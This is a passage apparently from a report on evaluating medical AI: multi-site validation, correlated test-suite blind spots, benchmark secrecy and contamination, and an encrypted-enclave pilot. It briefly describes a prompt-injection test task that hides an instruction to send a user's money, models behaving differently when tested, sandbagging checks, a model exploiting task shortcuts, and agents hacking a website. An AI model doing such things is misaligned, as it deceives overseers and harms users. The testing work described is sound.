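The six-point figure is invented, but hospitals' experience with an older kind of AI suggests it is realistic. In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records for many US hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*).

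In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of only 0.63 on their own patients. Part of the gap between this result and Epic's came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise. A result from one hospital also could not show whether the model performed poorly everywhere or only at Michigan.

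A later study of nine hospitals largely answered this. Patel and colleagues list the nine results as 0.54, 0.56, 0.60, 0.66, 0.69, 0.69, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.72. All were below Epic's range, but they varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The hospital with the lowest result had the most data, from almost 234,000 patient encounters. An estimate for all nine hospitals based on that one alone would have been about 0.11 too low, despite its tiny margin of error.

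The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across the nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Testing at a single hospital could have shown that the model worked badly there, but not what that hospital had in common with others where it did too.

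Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, consistent with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86, and it beat the first version at every site. Outside tests had already supported Epic's figures for its model for predicting when a patient's condition will deteriorate. Patel and colleagues combined results from 15 sites and patient groups and got an average of 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own data.

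The four health systems still found differences that matter in practice. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to alert at a risk score of 14, but Emory Healthcare in Georgia could wait until 37. Michigan would have missed more patients with Emory's setting. The model also had no usable score for about 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients, who met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available. At Emory, the figure was about 10%.

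Wong and colleagues could not say how the model performs without local adjustment, because all four health systems had adjusted it beforehand. Doctors at these hospitals were also responding to its alerts. If an alert prompted a doctor to order tests and antibiotics, the patient was more likely to meet the study's definition of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate.

### Pooled X-rays

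Combining data from several hospitals can also make a model look better than it is. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained to detect pneumonia using X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

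Much of the higher score probably came from recognising the hospital. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Another model correctly identified an X-ray's source from the image alone more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, would give an AUROC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues scored the two hospitals separately, the pneumonia model's AUROC fell to 0.805 and 0.733.

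The pooled score was therefore higher than the score at either hospital. Partners in a joint test can avoid this by scoring each site separately before averaging.

The fall in Indiana is less certain than it looks, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia and the confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885. The X-ray and sepsis models also differ from chatbots, which companies do not usually train on records from one or two hospitals. A chatbot's performance may vary less from place to place, but confirming that would require testing it in several places.

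Testing a model at several institutions does not remove the need to test it again later. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability of a deep learning model*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) found that a model for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set extended almost a year further into the pandemic.

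### Failures that every suite misses

An average is a poor measure of rare but dangerous failures, such as the false reassurance given to the man on warfarin. Catching such failures depends mainly on whether anyone thought to test for them.

Suppose four institutions each write a suite of tests, and each suite misses 30% of a model's dangerous failures. If the suites miss failures independently, the chance that all four miss a given failure is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%.

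Now suppose that one failure in ten is of a kind that no suite covers. Perhaps all four institutions wrote their items in English and none included a patient under 18. Each suite still misses 30% of failures overall, which means that it misses all of the uncovered tenth and about 22% of the rest. If the suites are independent on the rest, the chance that all four miss a failure is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222⁴ ≈ 0.10

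This is more than 12 times the earlier figure, although no individual suite has become any worse.

| Number of suites | Failures missed by all, if independent | Failures missed by all, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 10% |

If the test suites share a blind spot, the second suite helps a lot, but the fourth adds almost nothing. A hundred more suites of the same kind would still leave 10% of failures undetected.

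Suites can miss the same failures even without a complete blind spot, because some failures are harder for everyone to anticipate. Suppose each suite misses half of the harder failures and a tenth of the easier ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each suite then misses 30% of failures overall. About 3% of failures would escape all four suites, which is about four times the 0.8% obtained by multiplying the four 30% miss rates together.

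### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence long before chatbot benchmarks existed. Some had proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. The method works best if the teams make different mistakes.

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at a university in Virginia and another in California to each write a program that decides whether radar signals show an incoming missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million inputs.

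Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post on software research, puts the number expected from independent failures at 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One of the Virginia programs failed on 323 inputs, and one of the California programs failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably not have failed together even once.

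Some of the shared mistakes resemble the blind spots in a rubric. The programs had to work out whether three points lay on a straight line, which can be done by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. In a questionnaire, the students had named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment.

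Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students and got a similar result. They tested 48 programs written by agents from several companies and found 429 inputs on which two or more failed, compared with about 115 expected. They traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

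Extra versions still helped. A single program failed 387 times per million inputs on average, while a majority vote among three separately written programs failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed less than once per million inputs on average.

Writing a program differs from writing a medical test, so these numbers don't measure how much two hospitals' suites overlap. Testers also have an advantage over programmers, because one suite is enough to catch a dangerous failure if somebody reads its results separately, while a majority vote among three programs needs two of them to be right.

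Knight and Leveson advised against relying on chance to produce diversity. They pointed out that hardware designers look for ways all copies of a part could fail together and change the designs to prevent it. The partners in a joint benchmark could similarly compare their lists of topics before writing any items and assign the topics that no one has listed.

### NOHARM

Adam Rodman, the physician who called for trusted third-party benchmarks, has since helped to build one, called NOHARM, with the ARISE research network. It tests the advice that AI systems give when a primary care doctor asks for a specialist's opinion. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 basic cases from ten specialties, plus 1,000 variants with details changed in ways that should not affect the advice.

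The rubrics list 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or prescribing a particular antibiotic. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 by how far its benefits outweighed its harms. A model loses points for recommending harmful actions and for leaving out important ones.

The 29 physician raters came from many institutions. Wu and colleagues also had specialists from different institutions review each case, so that one hospital's habits would not determine the right answer. In 61% of cases, the review led to small changes, such as an additional test, an acceptable alternative or a missing detail. A second specialist from the same hospital would probably have made some of these changes too, so the figure overstates what reviewers from other institutions added.

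Following a model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a rubric that penalised only bad advice would have missed. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was better than no advice.

NOHARM also produced the opposite result from the test at NYU Langone, in which general models beat two clinical tools. In NOHARM, four clinical tools did better as a group than the four leading general models. The tests measured different things. Much of the NYU study used exam questions and HealthBench items, while NOHARM rewards a complete plan for the patient.

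The difference may also have come partly from how the researchers reached the products. The NYU team typed its questions into the clinical tools' websites, while Wu and colleagues had automated access to the tools in their main test. When they also entered some cases by hand, every product they could test both ways scored lower. They ran the two tests on different dates, so the products may have changed in between. Even so, the lower scores give some support to the complaint that the NYU comparison was unfair to the clinical tools. A hospital that had read only one of the two studies would have been too confident about which kind of product to buy.

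The cases are much less diverse than the physicians. All 100 come from Stanford Health Care, so J is 1 in the formula for the average. The 1,000 variants are reworked versions of the same cases, so J is still 1 when they are included. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings mainly reflect practice at academic medical centres.

MedHELM also uses private records from Stanford Health Care, and Nigam Shah worked on both MedHELM and NOHARM. A hospital that consults both therefore gets less independent evidence than it would from two unrelated benchmarks. HealthBench came from one company, but its physicians had practised in 60 countries, so on that measure it is more diverse than NOHARM. Counting institutions is a poor way to measure diversity if they share patients, researchers or a funder.

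### The International Network's joint tests

Government institutes have tried to test models together across countries and languages. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first two joint tests took place in November 2024 and February 2025, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*.

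Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second test, which examined whether results change with the language (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate chapters on nine languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu.

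The third test covered agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and another on cybersecurity, led by the United Kingdom. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third joint testing exercise* (2025), the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity strand.

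In one type of task in the Singapore strand, a user asks an agent to do something harmless, such as reading a file. The file contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, and the agent passes if it does not obey. The members translated the tasks from English into eight languages, and native speakers checked the translations.

The partners raised problems that a team working only in English would probably have missed. Translating the tasks was fairly simple, but translating the agents' software tools was harder. Programmers around the world leave some parts of their code in English, so the members had to agree on which parts to translate in each language. Grading also needed attention because the developer of one of the two model graders claimed support only for English. The second joint test had used one model grader, and the members added another for the third to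 compare the two.

People also reviewed the model graders' decisions, but they could see those decisions while they worked. A reviewer who has just read that an agent passed may be less likely to notice that it failed. The reported rate of disagreement between people and graders could therefore be too low.

Kenya wrote ten of the 158 tasks in the Singapore strand, all of them new fraud tasks with their own tools. The rest came from seven public collections, although the members adapted many of them. Institutes that translate the same tasks can learn a lot about languages, but they still share one idea of what fraud looks like. Kenya's tasks are closer to what a multi-institution suite needs.

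Seah and colleagues call the tested models A and B instead of naming them, and say their main purpose was to improve testing methods. This may have made cooperation easier, but readers cannot use the strand on fraud and leaks to hold a particular company to its claims.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice*, its first guidance for outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the guidance at a meeting in Seoul. *Best Practice* recommends varied test items, so that a quirk shared by many of them does not distort the result. It also warns that automatic grading can push testers towards whatever a machine can score easily. It does not cover how to write a new benchmark or interpret the results, so it offers little help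 to institutions that want to combine their tests.

### Shared graders

Institutions that write their items separately can still share mistakes if the same model grades all the answers. Using a different model at each institution may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answers, especially when they come from the same developer or are highly accurate. Testers want accurate graders, which makes shared errors more likely.

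A different kind of grader may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of AI grader, using two from different vendors. Both types tended to be wrong on the same cases, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the people whose ratings served as the standard.

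There is some evidence that combining models from different companies helps. Wu and colleagues had AI models review one another's medical advice, and mixed teams did better than models from one company reviewing their own work. The experiment tested giving advice rather than grading it, but it suggests that the models' errors do not overlap completely.

If each institution uses its own grader, the scores may also not be comparable. One hospital's 4 out of 5 could mean the same as another's 3. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study in which different language models graded answers and agreed with each other almost no more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.04), although each model was consistent with itself.

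The Network's guidance recommends using the same rubrics and graders for every model in a comparison. This keeps the scores comparable but also lets one grader's mistakes affect all of them. The guidance reduces this risk by suggesting several graders and requiring a check against human ratings on a representative sample. In a joint benchmark, each institution could rate a sample of its own items, which would show whether a grader that works well in Boston also works in Nairobi.

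### When an average hides a dangerous site

Suppose a model gives safe advice in 95% of cases at nine hospitals and 60% at a tenth, where many patients write in a language it handles badly. Its average is 91.5%. A second model that scores 91% at all ten would rank lower by average, although most people would consider it safer.

The Network's guidance recommends average scores for describing typical performance and worst-case figures for assessing risk. A joint benchmark should therefore report the lowest hospital score alongside the average. But the lowest of ten scores tends to be too low by chance, through the same selection effect that inflates the score of the best of ten model versions. With 100 items per hospital and the standard deviation of 45 points used earlier, each hospital's score has a standard error of 4.5 points. Even if the model were equally good at every hospital, the lowest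 score would on average be about 7 points below the true value.

Ten hospitals with 100 items each can produce a reliable average, but 100 items are too few to judge any one hospital precisely. A gap of 8 points may well be luck, although a gap of 35 points is far too large for that. The partners could run a second set of items at the lowest-scoring hospital before drawing conclusions about it.

### Obstacles to pooling

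Hospitals cannot freely share patient records with one another. For NOHARM, physicians rewrote each Stanford case by hand, changing details such as exact age, laboratory results and medications while keeping the medical problem the same. This protects patients and lets others use the cases, but it takes physicians' time and may remove some of the odd details that make real records difficult.

Wong and colleagues avoided sharing records. Each health system analysed its own patients using the same method, and the researchers combined only the results. A chatbot benchmark could work the same way, with each hospital running the model on its own cases and publishing a score. Outsiders could not then check the items or the grading, so partners would have to trust one another's work or send someone to inspect it.

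Institutions also define and label conditions differently. Michigan and Epic counted different patients as having sepsis. In the X-ray study, people labelled the Indiana images after reading radiologists' reports, while the NIH and Mount Sinai used two different computer programs to label theirs. Some of the apparent difference between hospitals may therefore have come from labelling. Wong and colleagues applied one clinical definition of sepsis at all four health systems, which made the results comparable. However, that definition counted only patients whose doctors had ordered tests and antibiotics, so at all four health systems it would have missed patients whose infections nobody recognised.

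Partners must also agree on how much each site should count. Suppose model A scores 90% at a large city hospital and 70% at a rural clinic, while model B scores 84% and 82%. If the hospital treats nine times as many patients and the partners weight the scores by patient numbers, model A wins by 88% to 84%. If both sites count equally, model B wins by 83% to 80%. Weighting by patients suits someone who wants to know how most people will fare, while equal weights give small communities more protection. The partners can't use statistics to settle which is right, but they can choose the weights before they see any results and publish each site's score so that readers can apply their own weights.

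The same problem comes up within a single rubric. NOHARM counts an error as severe only if all three physicians rate it severe, and otherwise lowers it to a milder category. This prevents one unusually cautious physician from dominating the score. But if only one of the three has seen a particular drug reaction kill a patient, the rule gives less weight to the knowledge an outside partner was supposed to provide.

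## Running the test without leaking the questions or the model

A company that sees a test in advance can train its model on the questions, so testers want to keep them secret. The company wants to keep others from seeing its model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, because anyone who copied them could run the model without the company. Readers would like to check both the questions and the weights, because otherwise they have to take the score on trust.

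Testers can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers, so nobody else sees the questions. But the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini run only on computers that their companies control, so either the company has to receive the questions or the tester has to receive the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside tester who has received a leading model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark.

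In practice, the tester sends the questions to the company. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that this makes both the results and the tester's independence harder to trust. A company that can read the questions learns what the tester is worried about and could fix only those cases.

### How a model gets to see the questions

Contamination usually starts when a benchmark is published, because companies train models on text from the web, which includes benchmark questions, their answers and people's discussions of them. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an early example in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark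 data in roughly half of 31 models.

The effect on a score is easy to estimate. Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the items, chosen at random, and has a true accuracy of p on the rest. Then

score = c + (1 − c) × p

A model with a true accuracy of 70% that has memorised a tenth of the items will score 73%, enough to beat a model that scores 72% without having memorised any. A weaker model gains more from the same leak, because it would otherwise have got more of the memorised items wrong. A model with a true accuracy of 40%, for example, will score 46%.

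Companies can search their training data for known benchmark questions and remove them. Some benchmark writers put a distinctive string of characters in their files to make this easier, but people copy questions into papers and forum posts without the string. A company also can't filter out a private question if it doesn't know the question is part of a test.

Models can also look up answers during the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) counts this as contamination too. The NYU Langone researchers left web search on when they tested general models on MedQA and HealthBench. Both benchmarks are online, so the models may have looked up some of the answers.

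Private questions can leak through the test itself. A tester usually reaches a commercial model through its programming interface (API). Each request contains the full question in readable form, and the company could store it. An employee collecting training examples might later include the stored requests without knowing that some came from a benchmark. The NYU Langone team never published its full set of clinicians' questions, but every question passed through the systems of the companies whose products it tested.

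Using a commercial model as the grader creates another leak, because the tester sends the model's developer the question, the reply and the rubric. A tester can avoid this by running an open-weight grader on its own computers, provided the grader's scores match those of human experts closely enough.

Companies already offer some protection. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that outside evaluators use its API with settings that prevent the company from storing content. According to Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026), Google has relied on similar settings and on contracts. Testers can't see whether a company keeps such a promise. But Trask and colleagues give no example of a company training on questions it received this way, so the danger may be smaller than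 with published questions.

### Five ways to arrange a benchmark

| Design | What the company can see beforehand | What readers can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public items | Everything | Items, rubrics and scores | Contamination |
| Private items and method | Very little | Only the scores | Readers have to trust the tester |
| Private items, public method | What the test covers and how it works | Whether the method is sensible | Faulty items are hard to spot |
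| Public questions, hashed answers | The questions | The questions, and any answer they can work out | Suits only short, exact answers |
| Private items in sealed hardware | Whatever the tester publishes | Whatever the tester publishes | Legal work, and trust in the hardware |

HealthBench's test items are public. Truong and colleagues classify Stanford's HELM, the parent of MedHELM, as having public items too. They give SEAL, a set of rankings run by the data company Scale AI, as an example of a benchmark with private items and a largely private method.

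They favour keeping the questions private and the method public, and their main precedent is the SAT, the US college admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested face recognition software in a similar way, using images that the vendors never see.

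Truong and colleagues point out that the comparison with the SAT is limited because a company can keep a perfect copy of everything a tester sends through its API, whereas a teenager forgets most of the questions. AI benchmarks therefore need stricter secrecy than school exams, or a regular supply of new questions.

In most economic models, some secrecy discourages gaming. In one, the evaluator announces two possible sets of scoring weights and says it will choose between them at random. A medical benchmark could publish one set that favours emergencies and another that favours drug interactions, then toss a coin after the companies had submitted their models. A company that dislikes risk would have to work on both. But secrecy is less valuable when preparing for the test improves the product. If a company reads that a benchmark covers head injuries and trains its chatbot to handle all head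 injuries well, patients benefit.

Keeping questions private means fewer people look for mistakes in them. Physicists could correct the answer keys of six physics benchmarks, and OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified, because they could read the questions. A tester can reduce this problem by publishing questions it no longer uses and keeping others in reserve. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, keeps a reserve for AILuminate, its test of whether models respond safely to dangerous requests.

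Hashing can hide answers while leaving questions public. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and the only practical way to recover the text from its hash is to guess. The tester publishes each question with the hash of its answer, and software hashes the model's answer and checks whether the two hashes match. Access to the published file does not give a model the answers.

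Comparing hashed answers works badly for medical advice. Two sensible replies to the man on warfarin would differ by at least a word, so their hashes would be completely different. Hashing also does little to hide the answers to multiple-choice questions, because anyone can hash all four options and see which one matches.

Hashing is more useful for showing that a tester did not change the questions on a private test after seeing the scores. The tester can publish one hash of the whole set of items before running any model. When it later retires and publishes the items, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

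### The pilot of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced that outsiders had tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without either side seeing the other's secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that studies how to audit AI companies, ran unused prompts from AILuminate on the model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately ran its own prompts to try to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, another non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the tests.

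Both tests took place in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory. The chips make a new key each time the enclave starts and destroy it when the enclave stops, and even the computer's owner cannot read the key. The chips also produce a signed hash of the running software, so people elsewhere can check the software before they send anything.

This protects a customer from the company that rents out the computer, but a benchmark involves two customers who also want protection from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate the difference with an old puzzle about two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires could agree on a short program that compares two numbers, read every line of it, and run it in the enclave. Google and a tester can't necessarily read every line of the program they run, because each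 may want to hide code as well as data.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. The company prepares its weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester prepares the prompts and any code for the evaluation.
2. One of them rents the enclave. This side can switch it off but has no other special powers.
3. Both sides ask for the signed hash and check that the enclave is running the software they expect.
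4. If their programs need to work closely together, they exchange dummy versions to practise with.
5. Each side uploads its secrets in encrypted form, along with its code. It may black out parts of the code.
6. Each side reads what it can of the other's code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions, such as basic arithmetic on tables of numbers, which cannot send data out of the enclave.
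7. When both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them.

AVERI encrypted its prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. It decrypted the model's replies and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the replies, and the testers could not see the model's weights.

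The partners published no score for Gemini. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google its findings confidentially, with a small amount of numerical data. The pilot therefore shows that the method can work, but the public learned nothing from it about whether the model is safe.

Trask and colleagues don't report what the pilot cost or how long it took. They say encryption adds less than 5% to the computing needed, but that figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chips, not from the pilot. The main burden was legal agreements and code review, which people have to do, so faster chips would not reduce it. Standard contracts and code might lighten that work after the first few tests.

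### How secret was it?

The participants wrote the technical report themselves, but they are open about three gaps in the protection.

The most serious weakness is that neither AVERI nor the checking program could inspect all of Google's code. Rebuilding the software that runs Gemini entirely from open-source parts would have been too much work, so AVERI accepted that Google would keep some of its own code. Step 6 is the safeguard against code that secretly copies the prompts out of the enclave, but it did not cover all of the code that Google kept hidden.

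Outsiders also could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system from its public source code to confirm exactly what was running. Google's own services both signed and verified the report on the enclave's software.

In theory, a cloud provider would need help from the chip's manufacturer to break into an enclave. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model under test. Using a rival's cloud would have given AVERI more assurance, but Google would have had to send its encrypted weights to a competitor's computers. The pilot probably protected the prompts better than a promise not to store them, but it still required trusting Google.

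The model was also an easy test case. Google has described Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and it had been generally available for over a year. It ran on a single NVIDIA chip. The largest models need many chips, and Trask and colleagues name running on many chips as the next step. Progress has been quick, though. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 trial in which OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used the 2019 model GPT-2 and five questions from a public biology dataset as stand-ins for their secrets.

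"Double-blind" is a misleading name for this kind of test. In a drug trial, it means that neither the patients nor the people who assess them know who received the drug. AVERI's staff knew they were grading a Google model, and a grader's opinion of Google could have influenced the grades. "Mutual secrecy", which Trask and colleagues also use, is more accurate. A tester could combine this secrecy with blind grading by running several models in enclaves and mixing up the replies before grading, much as the NYU Langone researchers hid the names of the systems from their physicians.

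Hospitals have another reason to want this technology, since it can allow medical AI to be tested on patient data without the data leaving the hospital. Trask and colleagues point to MedPerf, an MLCommons platform that does this. Researchers have used it with an enclave to test encrypted models that read medical images. To test a chatbot, a hospital might be able to use real records instead of having physicians rewrite each case by hand, as they did for NOHARM. It would still need to protect any patient details that appeared in the chatbot's replies.

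### Is it the model that customers get?

The signed hash identifies the software in the enclave, but it does not show that the company loaded the same weights its customers use. A company could supply a safer or more capable version, much as Meta sent Chatbot Arena a version of Llama 4 that it did not release. Even with the right weights, the public product may add hidden instructions and safety filters that change the answers.

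A tester could set aside a few dozen prompts that it does not mind revealing, send them to both the enclave and the public product, and compare the replies. Large differences would need an explanation, but small ones would be hard to interpret because most chatbots vary their answers even to the same prompt.

Early testing makes the problem worse, because the company is still changing the model. According to the Future of Life Institute, the UK AI Security Institute received an early version of an Anthropic model on 22 September 2025. Outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, and the company tried to reproduce them on the early and final versions. This is a sensible check, but the company under test runs it. An outsider could repeat a sample of the test on the public product in the week after release.

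Models can also recognise that someone is testing them and behave differently, and hiding the questions in advance does not prevent this.

### Levels of access

| What the company provides | What a tester can do with it |
|---|---|
| The public product | See the answers that patients or lawyers get |
| An API | Control the settings and ask thousands of questions |
| A version from before release | Find problems while the company can still fix them |
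| Records of the model's reasoning | Look for signs that it did badly on purpose |
| The weights | Study the model's internal activity and repeat a test exactly |
| Staff and internal records | Find out how the company trained the model and handled warnings |

A benchmark of medical advice needs only the first two levels for most purposes. The Mount Sinai researchers found ChatGPT Health's mistakes with asthma by using the product. The deeper levels matter more for dangers that may not show up in a model's answers.

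More AI companies are giving outsiders access to their models before release. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let a US government centre review their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has also given two outside testers, METR and Apollo Research, records of its models' reasoning.

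Outside testers often have little time, however. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo wants testers to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Still, a tester who arrives days before a launch has little chance to follow up a surprising result.

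Companies can also limit what a tester examines. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. MINT Research reports that the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training.

Testers who have no agreement with a company depend on its terms of service. Database companies have long used licence terms, known as DeWitt clauses, that forbid customers to publish benchmark results without permission. A similar clause for a legal or medical chatbot would let its maker advertise its own scores while preventing outsiders from publishing theirs without permission. A ban on automated use would be less obvious but could have much the same effect, since few researchers can type thousands of questions by hand. A company can also refuse access, as Thomson Reuters at first did to the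 Stanford team.

### Tests that nobody else can check

The secrecy that protects a test from companies can also prevent people from criticizing a bad test. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that under a US government framework for evaluating leading models, the public will not learn the criteria, the names of the evaluators or the reasoning behind the results. The government released 132 pages of records after a formal request from a campaign group, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, says they revealed the framework only "very partly".

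Testers can disclose a lot without giving away their questions. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists six things to report: who the auditor is, what the evaluation covers, its methods, the access the auditor had, how the auditor protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. The Canadian government's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds the exact configuration of the model and the uncertainty in the results. A reader could then tell, for instance, that a hospital had tested a chatbot with web search turned off.

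Disclosure does not help a reader find errors in the answer key, so somebody independent has to read the private items too. The tester could let a few specialists from other institutions check a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish how many faults they found.

### Outsiders at every launch

In May 2026, the person who wrote OpenAI's post about the faults in SWE-bench Verified proposed that outside organisations should run all the benchmarks that companies report when they release a model. A company would provide its new model through an API at least a week before launch and say which benchmarks it wanted. The outside organisations would commit to publishing the results on launch day. If the company preferred its own tools and prompts, the testers would run the benchmark with and without them and report both scores side by side.

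Two scores per model would be much more informative than one. Suppose model A scores 80% with the standard setup and 88% with its company's tools, while model B scores 82% and 84%. A hospital that plans to buy the whole product would prefer A, but one that plans to connect a model to its own software might do better with B.

The commitment to publish would also stop a company from withholding a bad result. But if companies choose the benchmarks, they can still avoid the ones they expect to do badly on. The outsiders could prevent this by running a core set of benchmarks on every model and letting companies add others.

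Testing through the API would also send any private items to the company in readable form at every launch, and a new model might come out every few months. A sealed enclave would prevent this, but the two sides would have to finish the contracts and code review well before the week began. Software can grade thousands of answers in a week, but a panel of physicians can't. For medical advice, the outsiders could publish automatic scores at launch and add the physicians' ratings later.

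OpenAI's guidance, published the same month, covers how to run a test rather than who should run it. OpenAI asks testers to decide what claim they want to support, then choose a setup that fits it. To find out the most a model can do, they should use the best tools and a generous budget. To compare models, they should use shared tools and keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should imitate a determined attacker.

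The examples in the guidance show that these choices can change scores substantially. When the UK AI Security Institute let models use ten times as much text on its cybersecurity tests, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some tasks. An outside tester who recorded the score without reviewing the results would have reported about twice the corrected figure.

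Both the guidance and the proposal call for testers to describe the setup in detail, but OpenAI does not offer to let outsiders run the benchmarks in its launch announcements. OpenAI also suggests its own open-source coding tool, Codex CLI, as an example of a shared setup for comparing coding agents. Its models may be better adapted to this tool than competing models are, so a neutral organisation would do well to try several tools.

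None of OpenAI's three claims quite fits a patient at home either, because the patient uses the ordinary product with its usual settings rather than the strongest setup an expert could build. A medical benchmark should include that version of the product even if the company considers it an unfair test of the model.

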